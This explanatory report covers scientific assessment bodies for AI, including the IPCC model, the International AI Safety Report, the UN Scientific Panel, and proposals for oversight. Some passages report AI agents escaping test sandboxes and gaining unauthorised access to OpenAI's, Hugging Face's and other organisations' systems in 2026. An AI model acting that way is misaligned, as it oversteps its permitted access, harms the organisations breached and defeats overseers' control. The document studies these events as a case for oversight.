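# Independent scientific assessment of AI: the case for it and the design of the bodies that do it

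## What a scientific assessment body is and which ones exist for AI

A scientific assessment is a structured expert judgement of what the existing evidence on a question shows, how certain that evidence is and where experts disagree. Experts write it for decision-makers such as ministers, legislators and regulators. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has brought scientists together to review climate research for governments since 1988. People who propose a similar body for artificial intelligence (AI) usually take the IPCC as their model.

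Two international bodies now do this work for AI. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published its first full edition in January 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), a United Nations body of 40 experts, published its first report in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is often mentioned alongside them, but it mainly runs its own tests of AI models.

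### Four jobs that people often confuse

"Assessing AI" can mean at least four kinds of work. One concern, that a chatbot could help someone with no training make a biological weapon, can illustrate them all.

A scientific assessment body collects the existing studies on a question, judges their quality and tells governments what they show as a whole. It runs no experiments of its own. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the founding resolution of the UN Scientific Panel, limits the panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe their work on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in nearly the same terms.

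Evaluation means testing a model directly to learn about its abilities, behaviour or safeguards. An evaluator might ask the chatbot questions about pathogens, or compare the plans novices make for laboratory work with and without its help. The evaluator needs access to the model, preferably before its public release. AISI conducts such evaluations.

Setting standards means deciding in advance how a test should be run and what result is acceptable, including how many novices take part, which tasks they attempt and how much help is too much. Companies may be free to ignore a standard unless a regulator gives it legal force. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the European Union, run evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

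With biological weapons, the companies that build the models have done much of this themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that several of them released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The experts had no part in those decisions and recorded them afterwards. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the wider pattern. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have begun to hold some models back when they cross certain risk thresholds, but the developers define those thresholds and no outsider verifies them. They also largely design the safety tests for their models.

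Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. In that report, the panel's members ask for independent third-party "assessment" of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft. They mean testing, which their own mandate does not include. Institutions' names are also a poor guide to what they do. The AI Office is a regulator, although it belongs to the same international network as AISI. AISI's American counterpart opened in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and has since changed its name twice.

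The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the UN's AI panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The panel's reports are to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, a rule that assessment bodies commonly adopt. Under this rule, the authors may explain the likely consequences of several choices, but they do not recommend one. The panel can therefore tell a government that nobody has run an adequate test for some danger, but it cannot order the test or tell the government to ban the product.

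### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

A sound assessment can still go unused. Researchers who study how science reaches policy usually say that whether an assessment is used depends on its salience, credibility and legitimacy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the fullest definitions of these qualities. The journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), is the usual reference for the idea that institutions have to raise all three at once.

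Credibility is whether a reader finds the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Few ministers can check a calculation, so they judge by who took part, which organisations backed the work, and whether anyone's interests seem to have influenced the result. Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is whether the information bears on a choice the reader faces and arrives while that choice is still open. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Legitimacy is whether the reader regards the process as fair, which depends on who chose the questions, whose concerns counted and who was absent.

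All three are perceptions, so they vary with the audience. In an example from Cash and colleagues, officials in a US state may trust the state geological survey's work on groundwater because it employs good geologists and submits to peer review, while landowners above the same aquifer dismiss it because the geologists do not know local conditions. The problem is harder for a global AI body, since a list of authors that reassures one government may put off another.

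Cash and colleagues also argue that each quality has a threshold, and a great deal of one does not make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, had little effect because the parties to the biodiversity convention, its main intended readers, were not much interested in the questions it addressed. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy. Participants from developing countries began to object that the process included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

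The support for this scheme comes from a review of earlier research, workshops with practitioners, and case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. That is a reasonable basis for a vocabulary, but it does not show how much each quality matters. *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts, 2016) later tried to measure this for research on the benefits that people draw from nature. It found that legitimacy mattered most for the research's impact on decisions, while credibility did not significantly predict impact. Perhaps all the research in the sample was already credible enough that more credibility would have changed little, in which case the result would be consistent with the idea of thresholds. Either way, it suggests that scientists cannot rely on good science alone to make an assessment influential.

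Improving one quality of an assessment can weaken another, and speed is the simplest example. The UN Scientific Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and had to present a report to governments in Geneva on 6 July. The short timetable made the report more relevant, because the findings arrived while governments were discussing the subject. But it also left members about four months to read, draft, argue and check, which gives sceptical readers a reason to doubt the findings.

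The IPCC, by contrast, has assessment cycles of six to seven years. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that this length allows an extensive review of drafts. A report on AI could hardly take that long, because the systems it described would no longer be in use when it came out. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the UN Scientific Panel's members.

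In *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013) report that scientists and officials who work on biodiversity described the same conflict. They add that legitimacy can suffer, because it takes time to hear every interested party and build consensus.

The three qualities sometimes increase together. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions they wanted a model of the local aquifer to answer, and federal hydrologists built complex models and had colleagues review the work. The manager of the local water district and a county adviser carried questions and answers between the two groups. Cash and colleagues judge that the resulting models were relevant and credible, and that the people affected by them thought the process fair. The arrangement had been evolving since the 1970s, though, and a new panel on AI does not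 have decades to build such trust.

### Independence and impartiality

Scientific assessment bodies often describe themselves as independent and impartial, frequently without distinguishing the two. Independence concerns who can instruct, pay or remove the assessor, while impartiality concerns how the assessor treats evidence and opposing views, including whether it holds welcome and unwelcome findings to the same standard of proof and whether its text includes the best objections.

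A tenured professor with no outside income can be about as independent as anyone and still ignore half the literature, while a scientist on a company's payroll can weigh all of it fairly. But outsiders have less reason to count on the company scientist to be fair, which is largely why independence gets so much attention. Outsiders can check who pays an author much more easily than they can check whether the author was fair to a hundred papers.

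An assessment body can also be independent of one party but not another. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the government pays its staff, sets its remit and could close it. No AI company can do any of those things. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the UN Scientific Panel's independence from states and its independence from industry.

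The evidence on the panel's independence from states is mixed. The UN says it neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings, and the members say they had full discretion over what went into their report. But the General Assembly appointed the members, for three years, and may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027. The UN also describes the members as "independent of any government, company or institution", while Oweke counts four of the 40 whose main job is at a large US technology company. All members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their employers, though their employers may still pay them.

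The panel's members promise to weigh the data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". The rules for the International AI Safety Report are more specific about impartiality. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, the authors should explain where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively, and they may record dissenting views when differences persist.

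Tucker and colleagues think the UN panel's first report falls short here. They object that it presents a smooth, broad consensus instead of showing the disagreements among 40 experts, and that it criticises developers for testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Both objections, which Tucker and colleagues class under independence, are about impartiality and would apply even if no member had ever taken a company's money. The critics do not allege that anyone has captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

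The distinction also shows the limits of disclosure, a common remedy. The General Assembly requires candidates for the panel to disclose any interests that may affect their "impartiality or independence", and the UN presents this rule as protecting both. Disclosure reveals an author's ties but not how the author handled studies that contradicted their conclusions.

### The main bodies

The names of the International Panel on AI and the UN Scientific Panel are easy to mix up. Canada and France proposed the International Panel on AI in December 2018. It became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental partnership hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The UN Scientific Panel came from a separate agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in 2024.

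| Body | Founding date | Founder | Size | Main output | Reads research or tests models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (for comparison) | 1988 | World Meteorological Organization and UN Environment Programme | 195 member governments; hundreds of authors in each cycle | Assessment reports, in cycles of six to seven years | Reads research |
| International Panel on AI (2018) | December 2018 (proposal) | Canada and France | No working membership under this name | None under this name; it became GPAI | Neither |
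| GPAI | June 2020 | Canada, France and 13 other founding members | 15 members at launch, 29 by the end of 2022 | Working-group studies and applied projects | Neither as its main task; it supports research and projects |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | UK government, on a mandate from the Bletchley Park summit | Over 100 experts, including more than 30 writers | A full report in January 2025 and another in February 2026 | Reads research |
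| AISI | November 2023 | UK government | A unit of a government department; its predecessor started with £100 million | Evaluations of AI models | Tests models |
| UN Scientific Panel | August 2025; members took office in February 2026 | UN General Assembly | 40 members | An annual report, plus thematic briefs on single issues | Reads research |

Several of the bodies in the table are connected. AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, both supply part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing a secretariat until the report finds a permanent international home. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the report. Agreement between the report and the panel's document therefore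 does not amount to two wholly separate opinions.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel divide the subject between them to some extent. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the first edition had covered. One reason they give is that the UN panel was going to look at the broader questions.

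## The case for an independent assessment of AI and the main proposals

The companies that build frontier AI models know far more about them than governments do, yet governments have to decide what to allow and what to prepare for. The case for an independent assessment starts from this gap. Since 2023, scientists, company executives and UN advisers have proposed several bodies to narrow it. Some would only tell governments what the evidence shows. Others would also set rules for companies, or stop them from running a dangerous system.

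### What developers know and outsiders do not

A developer knows what data it used to train a model, which safety problems arose and how the model performed in internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that much of this never becomes public. Companies have good reasons to withhold it, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. It also makes some safety measures impossible for outsiders to check. Researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, but an outsider who cannot see the data cannot tell whether a company has done this.

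Outsiders cannot easily learn about leading AI models by building comparable ones, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Bengio and colleagues calculate that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027 if that continues. The leading companies also have models for internal use that are more capable than any the public can use. According to the United Nations report, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

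Even developers can miss what their own systems are doing. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and testing. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. OpenAI's disclosure of the incident led Anthropic to search about 141,000 existing records of its own tests, where it eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

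Developers mostly choose which safety tests to run, and that choice can decide the result. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. A company that ran only the benchmarks could honestly have reported that it found no problem.

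Test results also need interpretation. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) credits this point to the researcher Luca Righetti, who wants evaluators to decide first what result would persuade policymakers and then design a test that could produce it. His example is a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

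All of this supports independent testing more directly than it supports a panel that only reviews research.

### What governments cannot easily judge for themselves

Governments have plenty of published forecasts about AI but no obvious way to choose between the experts. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that some experts expect AI to replace human labour entirely by 2027, while others expect it to be a very important but normal technology. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

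That range is too wide to plan by, but the possibilities depend on conditions that officials can watch for. Progress could slow if data or energy runs short, and it could accelerate if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Watching for these conditions is more useful than choosing one forecaster to believe. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues make the related argument that some dangers may require countries to act together before any harm occurs, and that it is hard to prepare when experts have no widely accepted account of where the technology is going.

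Findings about the present can also conflict. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The UN Scientific Panel's members take the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. A minister who read only one of these studies could easily draw the wrong lesson for another country.

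Few governments have the staff to make such comparisons. The United Nations report finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A UN trade agency reports that 118 countries take no part in the main international discussions about governing AI, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

These countries cannot rely only on the results of tests run in San Francisco or London. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. The panel's members give the example of a fraud in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Research on AI's effects also comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries, so a review of existing studies will reproduce that bias unless the reviewers look for the missing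 evidence.

A shared panel makes sense for this part of the problem because it can read and compare studies once for everybody, which saves each country from repeating the work. It does not give countries the ability to test models. For that, the panel's members suggest national or regional safety institutes and lending technical staff to regulators.

### The evidence dilemma

Both international reports published in 2026 describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues explain that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers.

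The UN panel's members put more emphasis on the risk that the evidence policymakers need for important decisions will arrive too late. They nevertheless call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

Rules based on computing power show how acting early can go wrong. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶. Lawmakers chose this measure because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Developers have since made large gains in capability by letting models compute for longer when they answer questions, and the thresholds do not count that computation. A model below a threshold may therefore be more capable than lawmakers expected.

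The break-ins of 2026 illustrate the danger of waiting for clear evidence. There was no clear evidence that the test environments were too weak until agents had escaped from them.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers have and others lack. Slow institutions and competition between companies make it worse, and would remain a problem even if the evidence were available. An assessment can help governments hear about discoveries sooner, but it does little to speed up the discoveries themselves and nothing to make a company delay a product that its rivals are about to release.

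For this reason, China, the European Union and the United States have begun to require more evidence from companies, through measures such as safety evaluations, published safety protocols, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. These measures are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

The dilemma is also one reason Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to frontier risks, which scientists understand least. The drawback is that evidence for some of these risks comes only from laboratory studies, modelling and theory, which leaves readers more room to disagree with the report.

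### Proposals for an assessment body

Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the idea returned in 2023, after ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of heads of government. That year Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and how to manage them. Ideally, countries from all regions would be represented in its main decision-making bodies, and scientists would make up most of its working groups.

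There was little research on the risks of advanced AI for the commission to review, so it might also organise conferences, publish research agendas and write a common conceptual framework, as the intergovernmental biodiversity panel had done. The commission would have no authority over companies. Ho and colleagues proposed that a separate organisation set standards and possibly check compliance.

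They thought their commission's aim was worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that a body with broad political representation could build scientific consensus effectively. They suggested that less formal advisory panels might cope better with the pace of the technology. Bengio was one of the 11 authors.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a narrower proposal in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), they called for an International Panel on AI Safety led by computer scientists and other researchers, with no diplomats or political appointees. The panel would not do original research or propose policy, which they believed would spare it conflicts of interest.

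Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out design principles for such a panel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the seven authors. The panel would deal only with safety and security, and would estimate when AI would reach particular technical milestones. It would respect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable giving it detailed information. It would keep out of original research, but would also help produce measures of AI progress where no agreed ones existed, and the two are difficult to reconcile.

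Ho and colleagues' commission differs mainly in that it would also study how AI could help poorer countries develop and how regulation affects innovation. A panel on safety alone could write shorter reports and finish them sooner. But those reports, like the Global Biodiversity Assessment, might have little effect on governments with other concerns, such as getting access to AI.

By 2024 the report commissioned at Bletchley had begun to appear, and the UN was planning a panel of its own. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN secretary-general had created in 2023, recommended an independent scientific panel whose experts would serve in a personal capacity. It also recommended a regular global dialogue on governing AI. That year's agreement on digital cooperation, the Global Digital Compact, included both ideas, according to Global Observatory's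 *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025).

Others wanted to keep the safety report under the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies like AISI. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says that under this plan it would be difficult to make the report legitimate and to avoid duplicating work at the UN and the OECD.

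Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, suggested dividing the work between the UN and another organisation. An article on the OECD's AI site, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, summarises the plan. The UN would bring governments together to build consensus on the broader policy questions, even if slowly. The other organisation would assess the extreme risks of powerful AI more quickly, with help from academic experts, and feed its findings into the UN's work. The division of subjects between the International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel now looks much like this.

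Bommasani thinks that such reports can identify where scientists already agree but do not give them an occasion to work through their differences. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading conference on AI research, provide that occasion. He wrote before the UN created its panel, and he wanted the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition he helped write, to continue as a review of evidence.

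Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, start with inexpensive trials. A working group could meet throughout the year, the conference could invite papers that try to settle disputed questions, and it could survey researchers before and after a public debate. He thinks suitable questions include which evaluations are trustworthy and which thresholds a law should use to decide which models it covers. Both questions depend heavily on technical knowledge, and lawmakers have already had to answer them without agreed advice.

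Attendance on that scale would make the result hard to dismiss as the opinion of a small group. However, the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani acknowledges this but believes conflict-of-interest rules can deal with it. Another weakness is that governments would have no part in the process, even though he thinks the IPCC won governments' support for its reports by involving them.

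### Calls for oversight

None of these bodies would have power over companies. Other recent proposals would also create "an international body", but one that sets or enforces rules.

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter about AI models capable of cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they want an international body to set standards for containing such models and to keep a register of serious security incidents, which should eventually become public. They also want companies to cut the models off from outside networks at first and to submit to independent oversight. They consider voluntary commitments insufficient. A month earlier, six large AI and chip companies had signed an accord at the White House with no formal means of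 enforcement.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, compared the arrangement with independent investigations of air accidents, which allow a whole industry to learn from one failure, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested a stronger body, a "technology stability board" that would regulate how companies test, evaluate and release models. A few days before the letter, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

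Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports that he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. The signatories may largely agree with him about what went wrong, since *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". But they see a reason for common standards, because several organisations made such mistakes within months.

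Some proposals go further. More than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, called in September 2025 for an international agreement on "red lines" that AI must not cross. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that the signatories wanted strong enforcement by the end of 2026 but did not say what the lines should be. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty covering any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. AI safety institutes would audit those models and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable.

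Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a smaller first step, in which everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI publicly answers three questions: who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An adequate answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure and evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop. An independent body would come later. It would read the full record behind important decisions and could order a stop. The public would see a summary of that record.

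This supervisor would read companies' answers, as an assessment panel might, but it would also judge individual companies' decisions and could overrule them. The two kinds of body could still help each other. For example, a register of incidents would give a panel evidence that companies might otherwise withhold.

| Proposal | Main task | Who would do the work | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
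| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | A scientific position on opportunities, risks and their management | Scientists, under a body of governments | None |
| International Panel on AI Safety (Suleyman and colleagues) | Reports on capabilities, safety and security | Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society | None |
| UN panel (High-level Advisory Body) | Independent scientific assessment for UN members | Experts serving in a personal capacity | None |
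| UN process with a separate report (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues) | Broad policy questions at the UN; extreme risks in the faster report | Governments and scientists; academic experts for the report | None |
| NeurIPS (Bommasani) | Scientific consensus on technical questions in AI policy | Researchers at the conference | None |
| Containment body (October 2026 letter) | Containment standards and a register of incidents | A new international body | Independent oversight |
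| Treaty on advanced AI (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audits of models above a computing threshold | A network of AI safety institutes | Can pause development |
| Public answers about control (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | Checking who can stop a decision, and how | The organisations at first, an independent supervisor later | None at first; later, power to order a stop |

### Objections to an assessment body

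Many doubt that the science of AI is settled enough to support a consensus. Ho and colleagues point out that the IPCC can rely on the robust discipline of climate science to resist political pressure, and that AI has no comparable discipline. One recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors, who drew on 14,000 scientific papers.

Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. People who differ on fundamental questions can still agree on smaller ones, such as the need for better measurements. For instance, experts who disagree about the danger of openly released models have largely agreed to judge them by "marginal" risk, the risk they add beyond that of existing technology.

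This reply is only partly convincing. Even with agreement to look at marginal risk, a minister would still not know whether that risk is large or small. But an assessment can report disagreement as well as consensus, so the objection counts mainly against bodies that promise to present a single agreed view.

A harder problem is that companies hold much of the important evidence. Suleyman and Schmidt expected a trusted panel to encourage openness by creating norms about what companies should share. If companies still refused, the panel would at least collect all the public evidence in one place. The openness they expected has not followed. Two international reports exist, and many companies have reviewed drafts of one of them, but the UN panel's members found in 2026 that access still depends largely on what developers choose to share.

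Under the plan for the International Panel on AI Safety, companies would share information confidentially. If the panel based a conclusion on company secrets, readers could not check it and would have to trust the panel much as they now have to trust the company. Legal duties to disclose information seem more promising than relying on companies' goodwill, but an assessment body cannot impose them.

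A panel might also give governments an excuse to delay decisions. Suleyman and Schmidt presented their panel as a step to take before "over-regulating", and Suleyman and Amodei were both running AI companies at the time, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect them of wanting study instead of rules.

Governments can act on AI while scientific assessment continues. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out. The October 2026 letter likewise asks organisations to adopt strict containment standards immediately, while governments work on a formal system. But one law does not rule out the risk that assessment will delay action, because an honest assessment lists the gaps in the evidence, and a government that prefers to wait can cite them.

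The remaining objection is that a panel may give one school of thought official standing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank, responded to the Bletchley summit with *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, which dismisses the IPCC's own reports as "supposedly authoritative".

Bommasani relays a more specific criticism from people who agree that the IPCC is useful. They say its search for consensus favours outcomes for which scientists can agree on a number, and so plays down extreme possibilities. That could be a serious fault in an assessment of AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

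The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Bengio, who has a leading role in both international assessments, signed the October letter. Someone who shares LeCun's view of the recent incidents may wonder whether that view would be considered fairly in a report led by Bengio.

The choice of contributors offers some protection. Contributors to the 2026 safety report include Hinton as well as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal technology". A second body with different leaders would offer more protection. Bommasani warns that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus, but some fragmentation may be worth accepting if it lets governments compare two independent assessments of the same evidence.

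## How the climate, ozone and biodiversity panels work

The IPCC, the usual model for an AI panel, assesses climate science for governments. Other long-running assessments cover the ozone layer and biodiversity. They differ from the IPCC most in how much control governments have over the text.

### One climate report from start to finish

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the first volume of its sixth assessment, took a little over four years to produce. It followed procedures that the IPCC adopted in 1999 and has amended several times (IPCC, 2013).

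At the start of each cycle, governments elect the Bureau, a committee that manages the cycle and selects the authors. Each of the 195 member governments has one vote, and each world region has a fixed number of seats (IPCC, 2023). Three working groups each write one volume, and one of the two co-chairs of each group comes from a developing country. The 2023 election ran so late that delegates left to catch their flights, and the number of voters fell from over 150 to 84, according to IISD's *IPCC Elects New Chair, Bureaux* (2023).

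Next, experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments decide whether to commission the report and what it will cover. For the 2021 report, the IPCC held this meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2017, and governments approved the outline that September.

Governments and observer organisations then had six weeks to nominate authors. The Bureau chose the team in January 2018, and its rules let it add experts whom nobody had nominated. It must aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and sexes, and a mix of new and experienced people. By the IPCC's count, the team had 234 people from 64 countries. Of these, 41% came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63% were new to the process. Thirty-six were review editors, who check that the authors deal properly with comments.

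The authors reviewed published research and sent out drafts for comment three times. The IPCC (2024) records 23,462 comments from experts on the first draft, 51,387 from experts and governments on the second, and 3,158 from governments on the last. It counts 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments as reviewers, so only about a quarter of the member governments took part.

IPCC authors must give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts of a report. When the report comes out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the answers. A reader who suspects that the authors ignored an objection can look up how they answered it, which disclosure of interests would not make possible.

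In the last step, line-by-line approval, governments and authors agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. Delegates propose changes, and the authors judge whether each change fits the chapters behind it. The co-chairs run the session and look for wording that everyone can accept. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over how to describe human influence on the climate before they settled on the word "discernible".

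Governments "accept" the full report as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without going through it line by line, and the authors remain responsible for the chapters. After acceptance, the IPCC (2024) allows substantive changes to the chapters only to make them consistent with the summary, and the authors must list these changes in writing.

Governments work so hard on the summary because it affects later negotiations. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes a figure in the 2007 report on cutting emissions that proposed how rich and poor countries might share the cuts. The figure became a subject of the treaty talks in Bali that year, though countries eventually rejected the approach. Governments' work on the summary also makes it harder for any of them to disown it later.

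Some countries have more influence than others on the draft that reaches the approval session. Hughes finds that the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom supplied 34% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the last two assessments. For some developing countries, the session is the main opportunity to challenge how those authors have framed the problem.

### Calibrated language

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people, so the IPCC uses calibrated language, which means fixed words for degrees of confidence or probability, used the same way throughout a report. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules.

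| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence has a separate scale, from very low to very high, and is not a probability. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. Robust evidence and high agreement justify high confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings without a confidence level or a probability. They should not write "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

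The 2021 report's estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, is an example of this. It was based on several kinds of evidence, including the physics of clouds, temperature records since the 19th century and traces of ancient climates. These were largely independent and pointed to similar values, so the evidence was robust in the guidance's sense.

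The IPCC's 2021 scientific assessment gave a best estimate of 3°C for the long-term warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. "Likely" means at least a 66% chance that the true value is in the range. The report also gave a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, meaning at least a 90% chance. It assigned high confidence to the lower limit of this range but only medium confidence to the upper limit, because the evidence against higher values is weaker. A government planning a sea wall might reasonably use the wider range, since being wrong could cause serious harm.

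Readers do not always interpret the IPCC's likelihood terms according to their official definitions. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, members of the public took "very likely" in IPCC sentences to mean a good deal less than 90%. Printing the number beside the word helps readers interpret it as intended.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that people in a group tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. This takes almost no effort, and any assessment body could do the same.

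### The Himalayan glacier error and the reforms of 2010–2011

The IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. No serious evidence supported that date. The authors took it from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's speculation. Reviewers questioned the passage, but the authors did not follow up their comments properly. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010.

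The claim was in a chapter and not in the summary for policymakers, so governments never examined it line by line. Ordinary expert review should have caught it.

The UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked, as Bommasani mentions. The council reported in August 2010 that the process had been successful overall but needed stronger management and more careful review. It also found that the 2007 summary on impacts expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence.

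Several reforms followed within about 15 months. In their guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to give a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to each key finding. In Kampala in November 2011, the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures for expert review and approval sessions. Its rulebook now also has a protocol for investigating and correcting possible errors, and rules for using sources that have not been peer-reviewed.

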